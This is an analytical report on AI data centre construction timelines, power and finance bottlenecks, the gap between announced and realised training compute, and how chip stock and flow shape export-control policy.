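The two Abilene figures are compatible. In June 2025, thirteen months after land clearing began, Oracle was delivering the first racks of chips, and the building needed about three more months to become fully operational.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The Emirati figure excludes any delay from the war with Iran. All their estimates are judgements informed by past projects, and the authors have only moderate to low confidence in those outside the United States.

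For the American figure, they took 20 data centres from Epoch AI's tracker and found an average of 13 months for sites that mainly generate their own power and 25 months for sites on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections have lengthened and the tracker may favour unusually fast projects. The headline figure of 24 months is the average of the two adjusted figures. If a site's power source is known, the adjusted figure for that source is a better estimate.

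Estimates of build time normally start when the developer announces the project, or when construction begins if there is no announcement date. They exclude the early planning and land permits that come before that. They end at first operation, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume another year before the whole site is running.

The order in which buildings open can matter as much as the opening date. Abilene had 127,000 H100-equivalents 16 months after land clearing, 509,000 after 24 months and 1,019,000 after 29. The illustrative 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP discussed earlier needs 186,000, so Abilene would have had enough when its second building opened, after about 19 months.

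### Finding the step that sets the date

Developers do several jobs at once when they build a data centre. Project managers estimate the finishing date with the critical-path method. They list every step, note which steps must wait for others, and add up the time along each chain of dependent steps. The longest chain sets the finishing date, so speeding up any other chain doesn't bring it forward.

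The table lists typical lead times. Most come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and the Abilene log. The figure for new power plants comes from Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Land and early planning | Varies widely, and often precedes any public announcement |
| Finance | No standard time, but often needed before construction |
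| Grid connection | About 3 years in Scotland, 5 or more in the rest of the United Kingdom |
| New power plant on the American grid | Median of 5 years from connection request to operation |
| Large transformers | Over 2 years on average in North America, and up to 5 |
| On-site power | 1 to 2 years, or 2 to 3 and more for large turbines |
| Construction | 13 months at Abilene, from land clearing to the first racks |
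| Installing and starting the chips | About 3 months for 50,000 chips at Abilene |

Suppose a developer has land and finance in month 0 and wants to open one building. It can start installing the chips only when the building is ready, the power is on and the chips have arrived. Installation then takes three months, after which the building opens. Construction takes 13 months, as at Abilene, and the chips arrive after 12. Grid power takes 27 months, including a 25-month wait for a transformer, while on-site turbines take 15. These power figures are illustrative. With installation added, they match the American estimates of 30 months for grid power and 18 for turbines.

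| Case | Building ready | Power ready | Chips delivered | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Month 13 | Month 27 | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| On-site turbines | Month 13 | Month 15 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Turbines 9 months late | Month 13 | Month 24 | Month 12 | Month 27 |
| On-site turbines, chips 6 months late | Month 13 | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 21 |

With grid power, the finished building sits unused for 14 months, so faster construction would not bring the opening forward. With on-site turbines, power is ready only two months after the building, so a small change can make a different step determine the opening date. In the last case, the date depends on the chips. A delay in land or finance delays the opening by the same amount in every case, because no other step can start without them.

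The method also helps explain the fastest projects, which had often completed a slow step before the timing began. Colossus 1 moved into an existing factory and ran mobile gas generators before it received formal air permits. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which could supply its first two buildings. A developer starting on empty land without a grid connection is unlikely to build as quickly as either project.

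Satellite images of a real site can show which chain of work is behind. If the roofs are on but the substation is unfinished, the power supply is probably delaying the opening. If the cooling and power equipment look complete but the site is not yet operating, the developer may be waiting for chips or still installing them.

### What limits the pace now

Electricity is the most common cause of long waits. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power to American data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2% a year. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth would use about one percentage point of capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. That is still difficult to supply because developers want very large amounts of power in particular places within about two years. One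 power specialist at the insurer Marsh expects half or more of projects to miss their timetables.

Some of the shortage exists only at peak hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres cut their demand 1% of the time. Utilities already offer some developers connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained.

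Developers can also generate power on site, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites plan to use gas for this. On-site power costs more than grid power, but waiting for a grid connection costs even more. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt American site loses about $550 million over the site's life, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. The record for power at a single site has kept growing, which supports Dylan Patel's view that American power supply would not stop the expansion, although it can still determine when a particular site opens.

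Generating power on site replaces part of the wait for the grid with a wait for equipment. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its production through 2028. A developer without an order may have to use smaller turbines, which are still available sooner, or wait for the grid. Large transformers are also scarce, and makers cannot increase output quickly because they build each one to order and lack skilled workers.

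Local opposition to data centres is growing. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in a summer survey 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. This opposition will probably affect future sites more than those already under construction. If a typical project takes two years from approval to first operation, most of the effect on capacity would appear from late 2028.

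Finance has so far been less of an obstacle. In August 2026 Epoch AI used Anthropic's expansion as a case study to argue that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing capacity. Events at Abilene fit this argument. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so a wealthy company was still willing to take a site that could get power.

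The argument is weaker for the sites planned for 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so Meta's 1.6-gigawatt Hyperion would cost around $62 billion. In June it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a site's cost and usually arrives last, so a developer could still run short of money after the building is finished and the power is connected.

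## From announced capacity to capacity in use

When a company announces a one-gigawatt data centre, it is giving the nominal capacity, which is the capacity the site would have if the developer built all of it, powered it and filled it with chips. Realised capacity is the part that does useful computation. It is always smaller, and can easily be ten times smaller once we account for how fast chips really run.

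### The stages of loss

Capacity passes through six stages on its way to a training run. The developer announces it, starts building, connects the power and installs the chips. The operator then has to keep the chips available despite failures, and the training software has to make good use of their speed. Some capacity drops out at each step, so:

realised capacity = nominal capacity × share started in time × share of that powered on time × share of that filled with running chips × availability × utilisation

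Each share applies only to the capacity left after the previous stage. A loss is easy to count twice. For example, a forecast of how much capacity will open on time already allows for late power connections, so the analyst shouldn't deduct them again.

If the same share of planned capacity, say 60%, opened on time every year, realised capacity would be lower than planned but would grow at the same rate. An analyst estimating the growth rate therefore mainly needs to know whether that share is changing. To estimate the date of a training run, the analyst needs to know the share itself.

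### How much opens on time

The most widely quoted figures on delays come from *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a report by the market research firm Sightline Climate. It covers 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts, totalling 190 gigawatts, that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 projects, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts of this capacity were under construction in February. The other 11 showed no visible progress, although such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Wang therefore thought 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity could be late.

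Press summaries of these figures disagree, so it is worth checking what each one counts.

- The 16 gigawatts are worldwide, as Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) makes clear, and Sightline Climate (2026) also applies the 30–50% to global capacity. Sightline's figure for the United States alone was roughly 12 gigawatts.
- Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects, while Wang gives it as a share of capacity. The two would match only if late projects were of average size.
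- Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote that about a third of the sites would be late or might never be built. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).
- Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same numbers in July from a firm called Currence. They match the February figures exactly, so they are not a fresh count.

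Sightline's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. If only the 5 gigawatts under construction opened in 2026, 69% of the capacity would be late. For only 30 to 50% to be late, another 3 to 6 gigawatts would have to open at sites with no visible work in February. Either developers would have to build these sites unusually fast, or Sightline had missed some construction.

Knuhtsen, Barkin, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that Sightline missed a lot of capacity. Using satellite images, they estimated that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They think Sightline mostly tracks large, well-publicised projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in saying this, but other data support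 the point. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts opening worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 in the United States alone. Part of the gap exists because Sightline excludes small sites and older projects.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) provides a better basis for discounting announced capacity because it includes a historical record. About 72% of American data centres scheduled to open within the next four quarters opened on time. In May 2026 the bank expected about 60% of the capacity planned for the next year, and 50% over two years, to open on time.

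Plans for later years deserve a larger discount. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced in the United States for 2027–2030 will be added in that period. Its figures imply that additions in 2027–28 will equal about 66% of the capacity announced for those years, while additions in 2029–30 will equal only 26%. The 66% is higher than Goldman's 50%, possibly because a project that slips from 2027 to 2028 still counts within Rystad's two-year window.

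Delays look worse when even short ones are counted. The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) found that more than half of projects faced delays in 2025. That is compatible with Goldman's 72% if many of those projects were only slightly late or had slack in their timetables.

### What had arrived by late 2026

American data centre capacity grew by nearly 30% between January and late November 2026, according to a Goldman note reported in Reuters' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. The bank's May figures imply a capacity of about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the increase was roughly 13 gigawatts. In May, Goldman had forecast an increase of 13.6 gigawatts for the whole year. Its May article calls that figure "scheduled", but the figure matches the 2.2 gigawatts that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 gigawatts that Goldman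 expected to open later in the year, after allowing for delays.

Capacity arrived at least as fast as the discounted forecast. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026) reports that in October Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by the same amount, to 90. In November Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counted 65 gigawatts already operating in the United States and another 58 under construction.

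These totals show that American capacity grew faster than in 2025 despite delays. They include data centres outside Sightline's list, so they can't be used to work out how much of the list's 16 gigawatts opened.

### Delay and cancellation

A delay postpones planned capacity, while a cancellation reduces the total. Suppose developers plan to open 10 gigawatts in 2026 but open only 6. If the other 4 are a year late, all 10 will be running by the end of 2027, but if the developers have cancelled them, only 6 will be.

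Delays and cancellations are hard to tell apart in aggregate data when plans are growing quickly. If plans grow 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay to every project would cut the capacity opening at any moment to 63% of the plan (1/√2.5). Cancelling 37% of each year's projects would produce the same curve. An analyst has to follow individual projects to tell which is happening.

SemiAnalysis reports that the developer DataOne planned 100 megawatts for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but only about 25 were running in mid-December. The first 50 were complete in January or February, 10 or 11 months after the announcement, which is still fast. In New Mexico, Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a Stargate site would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029, because the gas pipeline for its power supply has no approved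 route.

Some announced capacity was never likely to exist. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus named Data City, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there by June. A project can also appear delayed because forecasters misread its plan. Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas and scheduled only 50 megawatts for 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

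Requests for grid connections exaggerate future capacity even more. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of this to be phantom data centre demand. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so many of the requests that are withdrawn are duplicates rather than real projects.

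### Chips without power and empty buildings

Chips can also sit unused after delivery. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked powered buildings close enough to its power supply. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it couldn't fulfil for lack of power.

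There is no good public count of such chips. If, as estimated earlier, 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, the other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or in unfinished installations. Most of these were probably moving into data centres at the normal pace.

Few finished data centers in the main markets lack tenants. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that 1.4% of capacity in the primary markets that the property firm CBRE tracks was vacant in the first half of 2026. The worldwide figure was 1.8% in the third quarter, down from 3.5% a year earlier, according to the research firm DatacenterHawk in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). But a company can lease a building long before the chips inside start running. DatacenterHawk's total of 77 gigawatts includes buildings that tenants have leased before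 completion, so it does not measure capacity in use.

China has had the opposite problem in some places. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Many sites belonged to local operators with little AI experience, and some were too far from customers to serve them quickly. The estimate was not based on systematic measurement and is now more than a year and a half old. Still, a count of chips in China may overstate what its leading developers can use, particularly if the chips are scattered among small sites.

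### Losses inside a working cluster

Even when a developer's chips are running, they do less arithmetic per second than they are rated for, and the training run makes no progress part of the time.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes both losses in detail. Microsoft trained the underlying model on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 20% utilisation. This figure is the arithmetic the model required divided by what the chips could have done at their rated 16-bit speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second each. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speeds, which are twice as high, so the same run had a utilisation of 10% in that unit. A utilisation figure can be combined with a chip count only if both use the same rating.

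The run achieved 90% goodput, meaning it would have taken 90% as long without interruptions or slowdowns. Microsoft reports 51 hours of overhead, and from this Lockwood calculates in *MAI-1* that pretraining took about 510 hours. The chips were stopped for 14 hours and spent 6.5 hours repeating work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Slowdowns accounted for another 18 hours.

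Microsoft also used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares. The 8,192 working chips therefore came from 128 racks holding 9,216. Multiplying the three shares (89%, 90% and 10%) gives 8%, so the run did about 8 useful operations for every 100 that the installed chips could do in theory.

Microsoft didn't necessarily waste the rest. Its model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which saves arithmetic by using only a small part of the model on each token, but the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. As Microsoft improved the design, utilisation fell from 22% to 20%, yet the earlier version would have needed 1.69 times as much training compute to match the final one.

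Other developers report higher utilisation. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from the cloud company Lambda, puts most large training runs at 35–45%. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips with its MegaScale system, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). NVIDIA achieved 1,648 teraFLOP per second per chip on its GB300 systems, about a third of the 8-bit rating. NVIDIA ran that benchmark on its own hardware, so developers should expect less over weeks of ordinary training.

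Failures are frequent because a large run depends on many parts. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, so if repairs took a month, that share of the equipment would be out of service at any time. The table shows how much time each run spent making progress. It includes results from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newest of these reports, and from Meta's tests in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

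| Training run | Chips | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam | 6,144 | 77% |
| Microsoft, MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 | 90% |
| ByteDance, ByteRobust | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| Meta, later recurring run | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, usual recovery method | About 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, new recovery method | About 98,000 | 80% |

The companies define productive time somewhat differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The number of failures is a poor guide to the time lost. Reflection AI had to recover its run 103 times in 21.9 days, about once every five hours. That is less often than in the Llama 3 run, but Reflection AI's run lost more time.

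Meta's two largest cases show how much productive training time depends on fast recovery from failures. In most training systems every chip must work at once, so one failure stops the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. Each restart took 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time was spent training. Their new method divides the chips into groups of several thousand and restarts only the group with the fault. This cut the time lost to 3 minutes per failure and raised productive time to 80%, so Meta could get about 1.8 times as much training from the same chips. Outsiders who count chips or measure power would not detect this gain.

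Results from smaller clusters may not hold for larger ones. Meta's 32,000-chip run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Assuming eight chips per server, the same rate would mean one failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, rather than every 18 minutes.

The network adds to the difficulty. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link failed once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. Congestion can also slow a run without stopping it, and these slowdowns last 72 minutes on average.

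### A worked example

Suppose several developers announce a total of 1 million H100-equivalents to open within a year. The table shows this capacity at each stage. For simplicity, it assumes that all the working chips can be used together in one 90-day training run, with none needed for inference or experiments.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
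| Started in time | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Powered on time | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Filled with running chips | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Availability | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Capacity available for work | 283,000 | 459,000 | 659,000 |
| Utilisation, at 8-bit rating | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Realised capacity | 28,000 | 92,000 | 217,000 |
| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 4.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^27 |

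Multiplying the shares for construction and power gives 49%, 60% and 72%, which are close to Sightline's worst case, Goldman's forecast and Goldman's historical rate, respectively. The share filled with chips is a guess. The availability figures are based on results from Reflection AI, Microsoft and Meta's 32,000-chip run. The utilisation figures come from Microsoft's run, the middle of Lambda's range converted to 8-bit ratings, and Nvidia's benchmark.

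The high case yields nearly eight times as much training as the low one. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 3.3 of this difference, while construction and power together account for only about 1.5. How well a developer uses its chips therefore affects the size of a training run more than late buildings do, although news coverage concentrates on the buildings. The earlier illustration of a 10^27 FLOP run assumed 35% utilisation and needed 186,000 H100-equivalents. With the middle case's utilisation and availability, the same run would need about 360,000.

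The low and high cases are less likely than the middle one because they require every share to be unfavourable or every share to be favourable. That could still happen if the shares have a common cause, such as an inexperienced developer who builds late and also struggles to keep the chips working. The construction percentages apply to groups of projects rather than to a single building, which either opens by a given date or doesn't.

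### Which evidence deserves more weight

Deliveries kept rising while projects fell behind schedule. The computing power sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Colossus 2 set a new record for a single site in late 2026. This growth is compatible with a high rate of delay because a building that misses 2025 can open in 2026, and a buyer whose building is late can send its chips to another site. The AI sites tracked by the International Energy Agency should have about 50 gigawatts of capacity when complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They had grown rapidly to 17 gigawatts, but about two-thirds of the planned capacity was still missing.

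Chip sales and powered sites are better evidence of capacity in use now than plans are. However, chips awaiting installation should be deducted from sales, and powered sites may not yet be full. For the next year or two, buildings under construction are the best guide. Cleanview counts a building only when its foundation and steel appear. By that measure, new starts fell 28% in the third quarter of 2026, to 8.4 gigawatts. New starts in October totaled 4.6 gigawatts, but more than a third of that came from three buildings, so a single month's figure can mislead. For 2029 and later, analysts have little except announcements, which they should discount heavily.

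The most informative signs that an announced project will be built are those that cost the developer money. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a project usually leaves its riskiest phase when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Orders for transformers or turbines are also good evidence, since buyers of on-site power systems often pay 10 to 15% in advance. A grid request alone is much weaker evidence. Texas introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000, which is trivial for a large project, though it also requires proof that the developer controls the site. According to Rystad Energy, Virginia will require collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt, for contracts signed from January 2027.

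Near the end of construction, the equipment on site is a more reliable indicator of when a data center will be ready than the developer's statements. In September 2025 an executive on the Nebius project said the first 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered. Satellite images that month showed chillers for only half of it, and workers were still installing the rest in mid-December.

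## Whether compute is a stock or a flow

A forecast of an actor's usable computing capacity has to include both the chips already running and those that will arrive later. Arguments about export controls often consider only one of the two. Treating compute as a stock implies that a country keeps its chips when suppliers cut it off, while treating it as a flow implies that the country starts to fall behind as soon as deliveries stop. Both can be true because "compute" refers to several different things.

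Chips are a stock, and new chips are a flow into it. The stock provides a flow of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which can't be saved for later. If 100,000 chips stand idle for 30 days, their owner loses 72 million chip-hours and can make up for them only by using more chips later or finishing the work later.

Chip-hours produce another stock. Trained models, model-generated data and research findings all remain when the chips stop, much as enriched uranium remains when the centrifuges stop. A developer that loses its chips therefore keeps its models, although all these products lose value as better ones appear.

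### How capacity accumulates

The stock of chips changes from year to year as follows:

capacity next year = capacity this year − retirements + additions

Ignoring retirements for now, suppose an actor has 100 units of capacity today and has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about the current world rate. It had 40 units a year ago, so 60% of its capacity is less than a year old. The table shows what happens next if additions keep growing, stay at today's rate or stop.

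| | Trend holds | Additions freeze at today's rate | Additions stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 250 | 192 | 100 |
| After 2 years | 625 | 283 | 100 |
| After 3 years | 1,563 | 375 | 100 |

The middle column assumes that the actor keeps adding 92 units a year, the rate it had reached by the end of the past year (the natural logarithm of 2.5, times 100). It added only 60 units over that year as a whole because additions were rising throughout, and an analyst who used that total instead would forecast 160 units after one year rather than 192. Even with additions held constant, capacity almost doubles in the first year, then grows about 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

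Chip-hours follow a different pattern because new chips arrive throughout the year and so work for only part of it. If the trend holds, today's chips will be only 40% of capacity in a year's time, but they will have supplied 61% of the chip-hours available in between. If capacity has grown steadily at 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would need only about 13 months to repeat all the work the actor's chips have ever done.

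### How long chips stay in service

Chips can leave service because they break or because better ones are available. Breakage seems to be the smaller cause. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of anonymous research notes, cites a Meta study that followed 24,000 A100 chips for 11 months and found low failure rates for individual chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and we don't know from her statement what share of those chips had survived, but it does show that a chip can physically last six years.

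Old chips lose value well before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and offers more computation for the money, which lowers the rental price of older chips. New chips also do more computation per watt, so an owner who can't get more power may replace working chips with more efficient ones.

The two Colossus sites have about 720 and 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If an owner replaced the older site's equipment with the newer site's on the same power supply, capacity would rise by 455 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but sales data would show an addition of 1,175. This discrepancy has little effect on forecasts as long as most new chips go into new buildings, but the effect would be large if power became scarce enough to make replacement common.

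Estimates of a chip's useful life differ partly because they measure different things. Before the current boom, cloud companies typically assumed about six years (AFP, 2025), but critics say AI chips become obsolete sooner. *GPU Useful Life* uses three years in one cost model, but notes that this may only be when upgrading becomes cheaper than keeping the old chips.

Epoch AI measured how long chips are used to train the largest models, counting from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. This is a small sample, and chips no longer used for the largest training runs can still do inference or train smaller models.

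If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly three years, only 6% of all the capacity ever installed would have been retired. With a six-year life, the share would be 0.4%. The assumed lifetime matters much more once no new chips are added.

| Time since additions stopped | Capacity left if chips last 3 years | Capacity left if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 99% |
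| 2 years | 64% | 98% |
| 3 years | 0% | 94% |
| 4 years | 0% | 84% |
| 5 years | 0% | 60% |
| 6 years | 0% | 0% |

Real chips would not all go out of service at the same age, so the decline would be smoother. The six-year column is probably the better guide to a country under an embargo. A company that can get new chips might replace its old ones after roughly three years, but an owner that can't has good reason to keep them until they break.

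Hardware lifetimes also limit how far capacity can grow if annual additions stay constant. Capacity stops rising when each year's retirements equal that year's additions, which happens at about 2.9 times today's capacity with a three-year life and about 5.5 times with a six-year life.

### What survives a cut-off

The best argument for the stock view is that when a ban on new chips begins, developers keep the chips they already have. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025, more than a year after the United States had banned exports of both the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek acknowledged that the controls held it back, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the company had still assembled a large enough cluster for both models. Estimates of the number and types of chips it had vary widely.

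The same thing happens further up the supply chain. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, but its chipmaker SMIC already has older ones that can make chips for Huawei. According to press reports that Rhodium Group cites, SMIC raised the share of working chips on its AI production line from 20% to 40% in about a year. That would double the number of working chips from the same number of wafers. A stock of machines can therefore sustain or even increase the flow of new chips after the supply of machines has stopped.

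Such a stock needs maintenance. The United States made its toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines, but Japan and the Netherlands restricted only spare parts and upgrades, and let their companies keep servicing installed machines. Rhodium Group considers this a serious gap in the controls.

Buyers can also build up a stock when they see a ban coming. Six months before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Western media reported that it might do so, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory. Rhodium Group expected the stockpile to help Huawei meet its 2025 production targets but not to solve the problem beyond that year.

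### What decides who leads

Supporters of the flow view can accept all of this and reply that keeping existing capacity is not enough. Suppose two countries have equal capacity and one loses access to new chips. If the other's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the first will have only 16% of its rival's capacity after two years, even though it has lost none of its own.

A newcomer can also take the lead quickly by adding capacity faster. After about nine months, a company that starts with 20 units of compute and adds 200 a year overtakes one that starts with 100 and adds 92 a year. Ranking the two by installed capacity at the start would have put the future leader far behind.

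The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, based much of its strategy on this view. Rhodium Group reports that BIS officials expected Chinese developers to become less competitive as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centres elsewhere.

*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If DePue is right, these companies' progress doesn't show how well they would have done with old chips alone. Their use of Blackwell chips does suggest that they thought the newest chips were worth some trouble to get.

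### Growth rate and time horizon

The two views lead to different advice mainly because they cover different periods. If capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, again with no retirements, then after *T* years the share of capacity added during those years is 1 − 1/*g*^*T*. The table gives this share for several growth rates.

| Growth per year | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time until half is new |
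|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 4% | 17% | 42% | 46 months |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 33% | 70% | 21 months |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 60% | 94% | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 36% | 83% | Over 99% | 5 months |

The last column is the doubling time. An actor's existing chips matter more than additions over periods shorter than the doubling time, and less over longer ones. At the current world rate, the doubling time is about nine months, so an analyst estimating what a company could train by next spring should mostly count its existing chips, while one forecasting 2029 should look at factories, power and finance.

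The right growth rate is the actor's own, which may differ greatly from the world's. Under strict export controls, a country's computing capacity might grow only 1.5-fold a year, so its existing chips would make up most of that capacity for almost two years. After the first nine months, however, its distance from a faster-growing leader would depend mostly on the capacity the leader adds. Estimating what such a country can do therefore requires different data from estimating how far behind it is.

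### What different rules act on

Export licences control additions to another country's computing capacity. They can slow its growth but can't reduce what is already there, so their effect starts small and builds up. A cap on installed capacity acts on the stock, and to enforce it the government has to know what chips exist and where they are. Rules on cloud rental act on chip-hours and can take effect quickly, because customers can't stockpile them.

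The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 combined all three. It left exports to the United States and 18 close partners mostly free, kept the effective ban on exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and limited exports to all other countries. BIS (2025) stated these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in teraFLOP per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) converted the main limits into H100-equivalents.

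| Who the limit applied to | Limit | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| A small buyer | 1,699 H100-equivalents a year, without a licence | Additions |
| A country, for ordinary licensed exports | 49,901 H100-equivalents over 2025–27 | Additions since January 2025 |
| An approved company in one country | About 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Stock |
| An approved company from the United States or a partner | At most 25% of its capacity outside these countries, and 7% in any other single country | Location of the stock |
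| An approved American company | At most 50% of its capacity outside the United States | Location of the stock |

The country limit was in practice a limit on three years of additions, although BIS described it as a "cumulative installed base", which sounds like a stock. BIS planned to measure it by adding up the licences it had issued since the start of 2025. Chips that a country already had did not count, and the rule made no deduction for chips that later broke, so a country that had used up its allocation could not replace old chips. The limit for approved companies was closer to a true cap on the stock. Chips that they lost, sold or wore out no longer counted, so a company that had reached its 2027 limit could go on replacing old ones.

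A fixed cap becomes tighter as the rest of the world grows. If world capacity rose 2.5-fold a year, the share allowed by a cap of 49,901 H100-equivalents would fall to about one-sixteenth of its original level within three years. The cap was also small to begin with. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under development in Malaysia, enough for about 2 million H100s, while the chips allowed under the cap would have filled only about 72 megawatts. But companies with their own approval did not count towards the cap, and a country could double its allocation by giving the US government security assurances.

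The limits for approved companies were better suited to a growing industry. The cap for a company in one country was due to rise 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, close to actual world growth. It would then have risen only 19% at the start of 2027 and stayed flat for the rest of that year. The percentage limits allowed more capacity as a company grew. A company with 30% of its capacity in restricted locations could get back to 25% by expanding its total capacity 1.2-fold, with all the growth at home, which takes less than three months if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.

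The choice of unit also affected how tight the caps were. Patel and colleagues calculated that 49,901 H100s have the same TPP as 13,166 GB300s, which makes each GB300 worth 3.8 H100s. By rated 8-bit speed, a GB300 is worth only 2.53 H100s, so the same cap would allow nearly 20,000 GB300s. The difference is probably because TPP uses the GB300's 4-bit rating, which gives a higher result. Comparing a legal cap with a capacity estimate therefore requires checking this conversion first.

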